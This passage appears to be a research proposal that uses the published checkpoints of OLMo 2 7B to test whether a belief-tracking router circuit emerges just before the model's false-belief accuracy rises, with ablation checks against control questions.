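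OLMo 2 would be a good model for testing the link for inferred beliefs. Its 7-billion-parameter version has published checkpoints, its false-belief accuracy rises late in pretraining, and Steele and colleagues have found a value slot and routers in the finished model. Researchers could look for both at each checkpoint, using stories where a character's belief depends on what she saw. If a router for beliefs appears just before accuracy rises, and removing it at later checkpoints undoes the gain without affecting accuracy on questions about a poster, that would tie the score to a structure that handles beliefs. If the router appears long before the model can infer a belief, the late improvement must come from something else, perhaps the step from what a character sees to what she believes.
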